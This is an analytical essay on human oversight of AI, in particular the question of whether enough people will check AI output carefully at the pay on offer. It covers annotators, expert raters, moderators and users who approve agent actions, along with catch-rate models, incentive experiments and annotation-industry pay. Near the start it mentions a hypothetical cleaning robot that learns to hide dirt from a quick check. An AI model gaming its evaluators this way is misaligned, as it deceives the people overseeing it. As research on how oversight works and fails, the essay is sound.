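# Willingness to Do the Work as a Limit on Human Oversight of AI

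## What human oversight of AI consists of and who does it

Human oversight of AI is the work of checking what AI systems write, decide or do, and correcting them when they go wrong. Some of it happens during training, when people compare two answers and mark the better one, and the company adjusts the system towards the answers they preferred. Some happens later, when people test a finished product for errors, or when a user reads a request from an AI agent (a program that carries out a task in several steps by itself) and decides whether to approve it. All of this takes time and attention, and much of it is repetitive.

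Researchers often ask whether people will still be able to judge AI systems as they improve. Oversight also depends on whether enough people will agree to check these systems, and do it properly, for the pay and conditions offered.

### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the general problem its usual name, scalable oversight. Its running example is a robot that cleans offices. The ideal measure of the robot's work is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training attempt, so designers rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor, and the robot may learn to hide the dirt.

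Suppose the robot needs 10,000 practice runs and a careful inspection takes two hours. Inspecting every run would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Inspecting one run in ten would take about a year. Amodei and colleagues mostly wanted the robot to learn more from that one year of inspection. In their main proposal, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the robot sees its score on only a small fraction of runs, but researchers judge it on all of them. It therefore has to learn which easily checked signals predict the inspector's verdict, and when they stop predicting it. In the version they found most interesting, the robot picks which runs a person should inspect.

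This first version assumes that the inspector, given the hours, gets the answer right. What is scarce is the hours.

The emphasis then moved from the effort oversight takes to whether people are able to do it. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) argued that with artificial general intelligence the problem becomes one of safety rather than human effort, because people may be unable to tell whether the system is deceiving them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, defined scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. They proposed studying it on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided laypeople and current AI systems both fail. In their trial, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better on two question-answering tests than either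 the assistant or people working alone. The newer meaning has since become so established that *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the 2016 paper with the question of how to supervise systems whose abilities exceed their evaluators'.

Both meanings are still in use, and the survey *AI Alignment* (2023) attributes the problem to both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the difficulty of judging complex behaviour. One definition includes both meanings: methods for supervising AI systems when good human judgments are too few, too slow or too costly to cover everything the systems do.

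The older half of the problem has had less attention. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of training on people's ratings, lists mistakes that come from limited "time, attention, or care" and classifies them as tractable. They may be, but time and care both cost money. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the 2016 and 2022 definitions and reports no known literature on scaling human oversight itself to large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments of automated research.

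### Four kinds of overseer

A crowd annotator starts by looking for small tasks on an online marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Krista Pawloski, an annotator in Michigan, told AWU-CWA, a union of Alphabet workers, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, that good jobs go very quickly and the time spent searching is unpaid. The annotator then labels a batch of items, for example by marking what a picture shows or which of two answers reads better. One worker remembered labelling satellite images and wondering what the labels were for. People who do similar work through a contractor have an employer and strict time limits. One of them, on Google projects, described fact-checking all day at five minutes per task. Of the 160 US data workers in the groups' 2025 survey, 66% said they spend at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks. The survey went out over social media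 and workers' own networks, so it probably over-represents people with complaints.

Expert raters do slower work that draws on a profession. Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). They grade work such as an AI-written financial memo or legal brief against a rubric, a detailed list of what a good one contains. People also have to write the rubrics. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by The Verge and New York Magazine, describes a former journalist, identified as Katya, who joined one such project. Several hundred people invented questions that a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed exhaustively what made it ideal. A single task took several hours, and the contract required monitoring software on her computer.

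Google's raters at the contractor GlobalLogic fall somewhere between the crowd and the experts. The sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reprinted a Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal that included interviews with ten current and former employees. One said the basic task was to read a prompt and two responses, choose the response that better fit the guidelines, and rate it for truth and for whether it cited accurate sources. Another said her time per task was cut from 30 minutes to 15. She now has four tasks an hour, each with around 500 words per response to read, fact-check and rate.

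A content moderator reviews posts, pictures and videos on a platform and decides whether each one breaks the rules. A worker for the contractor Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that checking a YouTube video paid for five minutes of work, however long the check took, though the video could run for three hours. A moderator who spends only the paid time on such videos gets through twelve an hour and leaves most of each one unwatched.

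Unlike other overseers, the user who approves an agent's actions is not employed or paid to do so. A programmer might ask a coding agent to fix a fault, and the agent might then stop every few minutes for the next hour to ask whether it may install a package, run a command or delete a folder. By then the programmer is answering email, and reads or half reads each request before clicking yes. Amodei and colleagues foresaw this difficulty when they considered having a person check a learning system's risky actions, since there may be too many of them or they may come too fast to judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names the same problem of speed for today's agents and adds that an agent may work outside the reviewer's expertise. This kind of oversight also interrupts the user, which is presumably why *The Oversight Game* concentrates on when a person should step in.

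Expert raters and approving users supervise AI directly. Annotators do so when they label an AI system's output, but when they label satellite photographs, they are supplying the standard that a system will later learn from. Social media moderators mostly judge what other people wrote or filmed, so they serve here as a comparison. Their work also involves large volumes, written rules and time limits, and it has a longer history. Moderation and AI oversight can overlap. Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer in Texas, joined GlobalLogic to rate Gemini's output, including summaries of meeting notes, and ended up moderating the violent and sexual material that Gemini generated, with about ten minutes for each task.

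### The thesis, and three limits that look alike

The thesis is that people could make most of the judgments needed to check AI, but that reliable checking falls short mainly because too few will take the work, stay in it and do it carefully at the pay and conditions buyers now offer. This is an empirical claim, and it could easily hold for crowd annotators but not for people who check advanced mathematics. It has no founding text and draws on labour economics, contract theory (the study of how to pay someone whose effort you cannot see), research on attention, and data on the jobs just described.

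A willingness limit exists when people could do the checking well, but too few are willing to do it for what they are offered. For example, ten friends asked to proofread a 400-page manual for typing errors could all spot a misspelt word. But most would decline, and anyone who accepted would be skimming by page 200.

Higher pay does not overcome a capability limit. If none of the same ten friends reads Hungarian, doubling their fee will not enable them to tell whether a Hungarian contract matches its English translation.

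A budget limit comes from the buyer, who decides not to pay for work that someone is willing to do. For example, a shopkeeper might turn down a reliable neighbour who offers to recount the till every night for a fair wage, because the shopkeeper expects the wage to be more than the money that goes missing.

Real cases are harder to sort, because what looks like a limit of human judgement can be the result of a staffing decision. The Telus worker who rushes through a three-hour video looks careless, which suggests a willingness limit, but somebody else decided to pay for only five minutes. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer at GlobalLogic, had to enter details on chemotherapy options for bladder cancer into a Google product. She was no expert, so for her this was a capability limit. An oncologist could have done the work but might not have been willing to do it at a rater's wage, and Google might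 not have had the budget for an oncologist's fee. Google's contractors used to let raters skip prompts outside their expertise. According to the investigation that Casilli reprinted, Google told the contractors in December 2024 to stop allowing this, and to have raters assess the parts they understood and add a note.

### Some terms from labour economics

A person's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which they will accept a given job, and it depends heavily on what else is available. When Katya first came across Mercor, she closed the page because it looked suspicious. A few weeks later, still unemployed and needing somewhere to live, she turned on her camera for the interview. The title of Roukaya al-Hammada's report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon, in the collection Data Workers' Inquiry, expresses the same idea: "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks". A low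 reservation wage gets people to take the job, but it is no evidence that they will read carefully while doing it.

Labour supply elasticity is the percentage change in labour offered when pay changes by one percent. If a 10% raise brings in 20% more hours, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity ε is constant, getting k times the hours requires k^(1/ε) times the pay. A buyer who wants twice the hours must therefore raise pay by about 41% if the elasticity is 2, but quadruple it if the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticity doesn't measure how attentively people work during those hours.

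A compensating differential is the extra pay that makes an unpleasant job as attractive as a pleasant one. If someone would rate recipes for $20 an hour but wants $26 to rate descriptions of violence, the differential is $6 an hour. Wages can compensate for unpleasant work in this way only if people know what they are accepting. Sawyer said neither her job title nor the job description had mentioned content moderation.

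Finally, a limit is the binding constraint if loosening it would increase the amount of reliable checking and loosening the others would not. Suppose a buyer has $14,000 a week, enough for 700 hours of checking at $20 an hour. People are able to supply 1,000 good hours a week, but at that rate they are willing to supply only 400. The buyer gets 400 hours, and willingness binds, because neither more training nor a bigger budget at the same hourly rate would add any. If the buyer raises pay to $28, people offer 600 hours, but $14,000 now covers only 500, so the budget binds. Which limit binds therefore depends on the starting pay, and finding out requires a proper test.

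### Two forerunners

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, argued for studying the human side of oversight. They focused on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. They guessed that debate corrects the errors of judges above a certain level of ability and magnifies the errors of judges below it, but nobody knew which side of that threshold ordinary people were on. They proposed to find out by having people play the AI debaters, so that the research would not have to wait for better AI systems.

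In one of their own informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, even the lay judge who was in the room believed the dishonest debater, because of a simple misunderstanding of the question. In the next debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge, including those who only read the transcript, picked the honest side. The trials were tiny, but the change in procedure seems to have fixed a problem that might otherwise have been blamed on the judges' ability.

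Irving and Askell also thought the job might take several thousand people, or even tens of thousands, who would answer questions and judge debates millions or possibly tens of millions of times in total. Their instructions asked judges to spend no more than 15 to 20 minutes on a debate. Ten million judgments at 15 minutes each come to 2.5 million hours, or roughly 1,250 people working full time for a year, which is far fewer people than Mercor hired in 2025. Headcount alone therefore does not seem to be the obstacle. Irving and Askell say little about whether judges would still be following the argument at their thousandth debate. They worry that human debaters might perform badly "either out of inclination or ability", which is close to the distinction between willingness and capability, but they do not extend this worry to judges.

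The other forerunner is *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, for which Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. All of them worked in areas with consequences for safety, such as cancer and landslide detection. The study looked for what it calls data cascades, in which a flaw in the data causes compounding problems later. In one example, developers trained eye-disease detection models on spotless images, and the models failed in use when the images had small specks of dust on them. Of the practitioners, 92% reported at least one cascade, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project.

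Sambasivan and colleagues judged most of these failures avoidable and put much of the blame on incentives, since the field admires people who build models and treats data as grunt work. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) makes the same complaint about those who commission annotation, arguing that their practices harm both the data and the workers. This supports the thesis up to a point, since people could have done the work well and did it badly. But low esteem for a job also makes buyers reluctant to pay for it, which is a budget limit. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 technical leads, founders and developers, but not the annotators, who alone could have told them what pay or treatment would have made annotators more careful.

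## How to tell which limit binds

Suppose a company's AI agents take one million actions a day, and its software passes 2% of them to people for approval. Each check takes three minutes. The company's demand for human work is

hours needed = actions × share that people check × minutes per check ÷ 60

which comes to 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 3 ÷ 60, or 1,000 hours a day. If an overseer manages five productive hours a day, after breaks, training and waiting, the company needs 200 people.

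These inputs vary widely in practice. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one system needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At a million actions a day and three minutes per review, the first would need 3,920 people and the second 2,960.

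Three minutes may also be optimistic. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), online workers checked whether single sentences written by an AI were true. In the run behind the best results, workers rated 14.8 sentences an hour, and the study took the majority verdict from about 6.4 ratings per sentence. That is roughly 26 minutes of human work per sentence.

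The supply of hours is the number of people who take the job times the productive hours each of them works. How many take it depends on pay and conditions. Suppose 80 people sign up at $20 an hour and the company needs 200. It would have to pay about $32 an hour if the elasticity of labour supply is 2, and $125 if it is 0.5. Better conditions, such as less disturbing material, might bring in more people without a raise.

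Even with all 200 people at their desks, errors can get through. Let *a* be the chance that an attentive person notices an error, and *e* the share of checks that people do attentively. If an inattentive check catches nothing, then

catch rate = *a* × *e*

With *a* = 0.8 and *e* = 0.2, overseers catch 16% of the errors that reach them. Perfect ability would raise this only to 20%, while increasing *e* to 0.9 would raise it to 72%. When errors are very hard to see, ability is the tighter limit. With *a* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.9, overseers catch 9% of errors, and full attention would raise this only to 10%.

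The company could make up for carelessness by having several people check each action. If their lapses are independent, eight careless checks that each catch 16% of errors will together catch about 75%, slightly more than one careful check. But this takes 1,600 people instead of 200, and it works less well when people tend to miss the same errors. In an early run by Jain and colleagues, individual workers were right 75.1% of the time and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time.

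A measured catch rate doesn't show which factor is low. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, describes a test by Anthropic in which 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a dangerous command planted in their session. An *a* of 0.8 and an *e* of 0.17 would produce that figure, and so would the same values swapped.

The two factors can also be hard to tell apart in principle. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* mentions a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks and did not look for evidence of a particular fault. One could call that either poor skill or a lack of effort.

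### Signs in the labour market

Economists face a similar problem when they try to find out what is holding back a poor country's growth. Harvard's Growth Lab looks for something "short in supply and therefore high in price", and then asks why nobody has removed the constraint. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008), a guide to the method, calls itself a "mindbook" because it suggests how to think about the problem and gives no step-by-step instructions.

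If the price buyers pay for checking rises, overseers are probably scarce, but the price doesn't show why. Oncologists who check AI advice on chemotherapy may be expensive because few people have the knowledge, or because those who have it would rather treat patients.

*How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a lasting period when employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and working conditions. It treats more vacancies, and vacancies that stay open longer, as the best sign of a shortage. Where there are no vacancy data, it looks at whether wages rise faster than in similar occupations and whether employers advertise more widely or pay staff to bring in recruits. The table extends these signs to the three limits on oversight.

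| Evidence | Willingness limit | Capability limit | Budget limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job openings | Stay open for a long time | Stay open only where the work needs rare skills | Few, with a queue of applicants |
| Pay for checking | Rises faster than in similar jobs | Rises only for people with rare skills | Stays flat or falls |
| Quits | Frequent | No clear pattern | Rare, if workers have few alternatives |
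| A reward for careful work | Accuracy improves | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy would improve, but buyers won't pay for it |
| Training or better evidence | Makes little difference | Accuracy improves, unless the task is beyond people altogether | Makes little difference |

These signs are hard to read in practice. Barnow and colleagues note that the United States has no vacancy data for most occupations, and that official categories are too coarse, with all computer programmers in a single group. No clear line separates a shortage from a market that is merely tight. Interviews can be inconclusive, because employers sometimes complain of a shortage while workers say the employers are using their existing staff badly. Barnow and colleagues studied home care workers, pharmacists, physical therapists and special education teachers, all occupations with earlier reports or evidence of shortages.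 They found no shortage in any of the four, and suspected that the recession at the time was a large part of the reason.

Employers who cannot find staff may also lower the minimum qualifications, reorganise the work or turn some of it down. Unwillingness to do the work could therefore limit oversight even when there are no vacancies. If the company fills its 200 posts with people who click through requests without checking them, its hiring figures will look healthy and the shortage will show up in *e* instead.

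People may line up for checking work and still do it very carelessly, so the hours that American data workers spend waiting for tasks don't prove that budget is the limit.

### What happens when careful work pays more

People often have a good reason to skip a check. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone. A right answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working it out takes effort that the person values at λ. If the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H, it pays to accept the AI's answer whenever

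P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses nothing, and the person would give up a penny to avoid the effort of working out the answer. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time is better off accepting the answer of an AI that is right only 64% of the time, even if they know both figures. The employer can remove this temptation by paying a bonus of λ/P_H, here 1.25 pence, for each right answer the person works out alone.

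*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also accounts for the rework that checking can lead to, since a worker who finds an error has to redo the task. Suppose a report takes an hour to write by hand and 20 minutes to check, and the AI gets one report in ten wrong. Checking takes the worker 20 minutes, plus an average of 6 minutes of rewriting. The employer should want the check if an undetected error does more damage than 260 minutes of the worker's time are worth. But the worker saves an average of 26 minutes by not checking, and may never hear about the damage. In the paper's model, a small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can also make the worker switch abruptly from checking the AI's work to accepting it unchecked.

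Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, each shown with an AI's suggestion. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. The second earned 3 pence for each correct answer, plus a flat bonus of 3 pence for each item they solved themselves. The third also earned 3 pence for each correct answer, but their bonus for solving an item themselves was 6 pence and applied only when the AI's confidence was low. People in every group could earn at most £1.80 from their answers.

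Without a bonus, people accepted the AI's suggestion 50.5% of the time. The targeted bonus cut this to 19.9%, and accuracy on images where people tend to beat the AI rose from 49.9% to 57.3%. This is what we would expect if willingness were the limit, because people took more care when care paid better, even though the most they could earn was the same. Accuracy over all images rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, probably in part because many images were hard to recognise however long people looked.

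The flat bonus made people accept the AI's suggestion even less often, but their accuracy fell slightly. The bonus paid them for choosing to "solve" an image, and many collected it by making that choice and then entering the AI's answer anyway. The experiment was also a five-minute game played for pennies, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond over months in a job.

Jain and colleagues tested AI assistance instead of money and found signs of a capability limit. On the sentences where the AI was least sure, workers who saw search results and quotations it had gathered were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for workers without help. Practice also seemed to matter. Unaided workers from the same pool were right on 75.1% of the full set of sentences in an early run and 82.7% in a later one. But workers also slowed down, from 25.2 sentences per paid hour in the early run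 to an average of 13.0 in the later group of experiments. They spent almost twice as long on each sentence, so some of the improvement could be due to greater care rather than greater skill.

The experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) separate ability from care somewhat better. When participants had no AI advice, putting money at stake did not make them more accurate, presumably because they were already answering as well as they could. When AI advice was available, money led them to ask for it less often and to answer more accurately. Even with money at stake, though, people with access to the advice did worse than people without it and were less ready to admit that they didn't know.

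Users who approve an agent's actions earn nothing for catching an error, but their attention also seems to be partly a choice. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One called the issue "more of a discipline problem". Another began checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. People's accounts of their own motives are weak evidence, but these participants said they could check and often didn't bother.

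A company could test its own overseers by planting known errors and changing one thing at a time. Some overseers would get a bonus for catching the errors, some training, and others more minutes per check. The extra minutes would show whether apparent carelessness is really a lack of time.

### The rival account: time and experience

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) also argues that human checking will be the scarce resource in an economy full of AI agents, but for different reasons. It argues that the binding constraint on growth is "human verification bandwidth", and that this depends on human time and experience. Willingness has almost no part in the argument.

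They give every task two costs. The cost to automate is the complexity of the task divided by the computing power and knowledge available, so it falls as both of these grow. The other cost is

cost to verify = wage × feedback latency ÷ experience

Feedback latency is the time it takes to find out whether a result is good. It may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment in a start-up. Experience makes a long delay less of a problem because an expert can often foresee how something will turn out.

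Agents take over a task once the cost to automate it falls below the human wage. People can afford to check the task if the cost to verify it is below the verification budget, the most a buyer will pay for safety on that task. The share of tasks that meet both conditions is the verifiable share. Companies may still give agents tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray's summary of the paper for MIT's business school, gives the example of code that arrives faster than anyone can review it and often ships anyway.

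For example, at a wage of $100 an hour, a latency of two hours and an experience level of 4, the check costs $50, and a company with a budget of $60 pays for it. If experience falls to 3 and the wage stays the same, the check costs $67 and the company stops paying for it.

Catalini and colleagues expect experience to fall because people gain it by doing routine work, which AI agents are taking over. They call this the "missing junior loop". In the simplest version of their model, the long-run level of experience equals the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If routine work takes half of people's time, practice takes a tenth, and experience fades by a tenth each year, that level is 6. If routine work falls to a tenth of their time, the level drops to 2, and each check costs three times as much at the same wage.

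There is some evidence that this process has started. Citing research that Catalini and colleagues also cite, Murray reports that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%. It is much less certain that this will leave the world short of competent checkers in ten or twenty years, and Catalini and colleagues suggest that simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience.

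Experience seems the more pressing of their two bounds. The company above needs 200 people for a million actions a day. A billion actions a day would require 200,000 people, still a small workforce by national standards. The total would reach 200 million only at about a trillion actions a day, with 2% still going to people. Short checks that anyone can do are therefore unlikely to be limited by the number of available human hours soon, whereas a specialist can take a decade to train.

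Willingness could enter this model in several places. The wage rises with experience, but it could also rise because checking is dull or distressing. The model divides up human time between activities without considering what would persuade people to spend theirs on checking. It also counts an expert's hour as an hour of checking, however closely the expert is reading. If experts work attentively only a share *e* of the time, then

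cost to verify = wage × feedback latency ÷ (*e* × experience)

In the example, an *e* of 0.75 raises the cost of a check from $50 to $67, the same increase as when the experts lost a quarter of their experience. A company whose verification costs rise cannot tell from the costs alone which of these has happened.

Feedback latency also partly involves willingness. Catalini and colleagues explain that checking a long-running decision can burden an expert even if the reading takes minutes, because the expert remains answerable for the outcome for years. A doctor who would happily read an AI's treatment plan but refuses to sign it is able but unwilling. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, uses "willingness" in roughly this sense. It lists willingness alongside skills and authority, and its explanation of the term includes tolerance for risk and a feeling of responsibility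 but not pay.

Catalini and colleagues consider one reason experts might refuse to correct an AI's mistakes. The corrections produce data that helps to automate the experts' own jobs, so experts as a group would gain by refusing. Catalini and colleagues expect collective refusal to fail, because if one expert refuses, a competitor will take the paid work instead. That seems right as long as the pay is good, but it only explains why experts accept the work, and they could still do it carelessly.

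### Is a shortage of willing people only low pay?

Many economists would say that an employer who cannot find workers isn't offering enough pay. If a company needs 200 overseers and $20 an hour attracts only 80, it should pay more. On this view, a willingness limit is a budget limit described from the worker's side.

Higher pay ends some shortages, although not always by filling the posts. Industry representatives told Barnow and colleagues that American pharmacists had been scarce when grocery stores were adding pharmacies and existing pharmacies were extending their hours. Wages rose, posts became harder to fill, and demand for pharmacists then fell. If the same happened with human checking of AI, the shortage would end with fewer AI actions being sent to people for review.

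A buyer can also raise pay only up to what a check is worth, which is roughly the chance of an error times the catch rate times the loss prevented. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs the buyer $5,000, and overseers catch 72% of them. A check is then worth $3.60, and at 20 checks an hour the buyer can pay up to $72 an hour. If overseers catch only 16%, the buyer can pay at most $16 an hour. Careless checking therefore lowers the wage a buyer can justify, which may well make overseers even less careful.

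If harmful actions become ten times rarer, even careful checking is worth only $7.20 an hour. Pay tied to accuracy then also suffers from incentive collapse, because careful and careless overseers will usually report the same thing.

The ceiling on pay does not fully answer the objection. If a check is worth $7.20 an hour to the company and nobody will do it for less than $20, one can blame the $12.80 gap on either the workers' reluctance or the company's. Asking what could close the gap is more useful. Better working conditions might lower the wage people require, and the company might value the check more if it had to bear the full cost of its errors.

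That second remedy matters when the harm falls on other people. If the company bears only $500 of each $5,000 loss, it will pay no more than $7.20 an hour for careful checks that are worth $72 an hour to society. It posts no vacancies at a higher wage, so the figures show no shortage. Barnow and colleagues, following the economists Arrow and Capron, call this a "social demand shortage", in which the market clears but with fewer workers than society would like. Catalini and colleagues reach a similar result for AI, and expect expert checkers to end up in fields where liability is high, such as healthcare, finance and defence. In cases like these the objection is largely right, and the limit is the buyer's budget.

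The objection is weaker when higher pay brings in people who cannot do the job. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) argues that companies cannot hire generic reviewers for high-stakes work, because it takes a physician to notice a wrong dose and a lawyer to recognise an invented citation. It recommends keeping such checks in-house, though checking AI notes still takes time that a physician could spend seeing patients.

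Suppose the company's first 80 overseers are specialists with an *a* of 0.8, and a raise brings in 120 newcomers with an *a* of 0.1. Everyone works attentively 90% of the time. The specialists alone can cover 40% of the checks, so they catch about 29% of the errors in all the work that needs checking. The newcomers fill every vacancy and cover the remaining checks, but this raises the share of errors caught by only five percentage points, to 34%.

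Higher pay may also fail to make overseers more careful, because they earn an hourly raise whether or not they read what is in front of them. Fear of losing a better-paid job might make them more careful, but only if somebody could tell that they weren't reading. In the experiment by Holstein and colleagues, all the groups could earn the same maximum, and how carefully people worked depended on which answers earned the money. If all 200 overseers stay at an *e* of 0.2 after their hourly pay doubles, they still catch 16% of the errors.

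## Who takes the work, and at what pay

Pay for checking AI depends mostly on who does it. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. In November 2025, the training-data company Mercor offered a large group of contractors $16 an hour for work that needed no professional licence.

Part of the reason for this gap is technical. A computer can test whether code runs, so AI models got better at programming by trial and error. According to 凤凰网, no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work in their fields looks like. Only a lawyer can do this for a legal brief, while most careful readers can tell which of two chatbot answers follows the instructions.

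### Two markets

The job board AITraining.jobs collects listings from the platforms every hour. Its front page, *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, showed 4,968 open roles on 5 December 2026, with a median advertised rate of $50 an hour and typical rates between $35 and $150. Pay varies widely within a field. According to the board's *AI Training Rate Card*, Surge AI was advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance that was open to US residents, while Volga Partners was advertising $24. These are advertised hourly rates, and earnings also depend on how much work is available. Someone paid $50 an hour who gets three hours of work a week earns $150 a week.

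Nobody has a good count of the workers. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), which the annotation company Scale AI paid for, estimates that nearly 200,000 people in the United States earned money from this work in 2024, plus 9,000 in full-time jobs. The estimate combines Scale's own data with an estimated market size of about $3.8 billion. Even if the platforms had passed all of that on to the 200,000, each would have received an average of $19,000, so annotation was probably a side job for most of them.

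Pay is far lower outside rich countries. An article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, reports that specialists in the Global North can earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but that such tasks are rare and hard to get. Most of the workers interviewed for the article did general tasks, such as drawing boxes around objects in images. Workers like them normally earn A$6 a day or less.

DiPLab's *Microwork in Egypt* (2026), a survey of Egyptian data workers, found that they earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, compared with a national minimum wage of $147. Of those who gave their main reason for doing the work, 83% said financial necessity. But they spent only 12.3 hours a week on the platforms, so they earned about $1.10 an hour, compared with about 86 cents for someone who works 170 hours a month for the minimum wage. Their monthly earnings may therefore be low partly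 because they can't get enough tasks.

### The Mercor case

Three 19-year-olds from the San Francisco Bay Area founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, using an AI interviewer. According to 凤凰网, the company changed its business because so many AI developers asked for help finding professionals to produce training data. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025.

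In Musen, one of Mercor's largest projects, contractors analysed videos for Meta services such as Instagram and Facebook at $21 an hour. Futurism, citing Business Insider, reported that about 5,000 people worked on it at its peak. According to *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025), which draws on Business Insider and Forbes, Mercor told the contractors on 11 November 2025 that Musen was ending because of "project scope changes", and shortly afterwards offered them places on a new project, Nova, at $16 an hour. A contractor who accepted said the tasks were nearly identical.

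Mercor's head of communications called the contractors' claims inaccurate without going into detail. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said the company had always described Musen as temporary. In an email, Mercor said the move would give people more stable earnings and more consistent access to work. That could be true, since some contractors had already seen their hours cut, and a person would earn more working 20 hours a week at $16 an hour than 12 hours at $21.

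Still, Mercor is unlikely to have offered workers 24% less to continue if it had struggled to find people for this work. It must have expected enough of them to accept.

The experience of Katya, the former journalist described earlier, suggests why they might. Mercor paused her first project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. The next offer came on a Sunday. She was to sign the contract and join an introductory call 45 minutes later, at 6:30 in the evening. She took the offer and worked until she had to sleep.

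Other people on the same platform earn much more. Ngo gives Mercor's average rate as $90 an hour, more than five times the rate on Nova. Pay varies widely even among generalists. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, an undated job listing, offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions and answers. Applicants need either postgraduate study or a bachelor's degree from a "prestigious institution" plus two or three years of experience. Mercor seems to pay this premium for signs of ability, since the listing requires no particular profession.

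All of these rates are for workers classified as independent contractors, and lawsuits have challenged whether that classification is lawful. *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says* (Koo, 2026) reports on a case filed in Texas on 8 May 2026 that accuses Mercor of wrongly treating more than 30,000 workers as contractors to avoid payroll taxes and benefits. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) describes a similar case against Surge AI in California. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle another, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, a blog post by the law firm King & Siegel. The classification affects what an advertised rate is worth, because American contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime. If the workers win, buyers could have to pay for some of the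 hours that are now unpaid.

Mercor kept growing despite the dispute over pay and a data breach in the spring of 2026. The breach cost it Meta as a customer, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that annualised revenue passed $2 billion in June and that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November. Announcing that funding round in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) wrote that Mercor had more than five million experts in its network.

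Mercor also says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. That is only about one member in 170, though the membership and weekly figures may be some months apart. Two billion dollars a year spread over 30,000 people is about $1,280 a week each. At $90 an hour, that would pay for 14 hours of work, or fewer after Mercor takes its share.

### Two surveys of American annotators

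Two 2025 surveys asked American annotators about their work, and each had a sponsor with a stake in the answers. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is the union-backed survey mentioned earlier. Oxford Economics surveyed people on Scale AI's Outlier platform and wrote the questions in consultation with Scale.

| | AWU-CWA and TechEquity | Oxford Economics |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to July 2025 | October 2025 |
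| Respondents | 160 data workers at 28 vendors, 15 of them also interviewed | 914 annotators on Outlier |
| Recruitment | Social media and workers' networks | Emails to randomly chosen annotators |
| Pay | Median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week | Not reported |
| Unpaid time | 30% are paid while no tasks are available; 53% take unpaid qualifying tests | Not reported |
| Motives | Remote work, flexible hours, few alternatives | Extra income (94%), setting their own hours (93%), flexibility (91%) |

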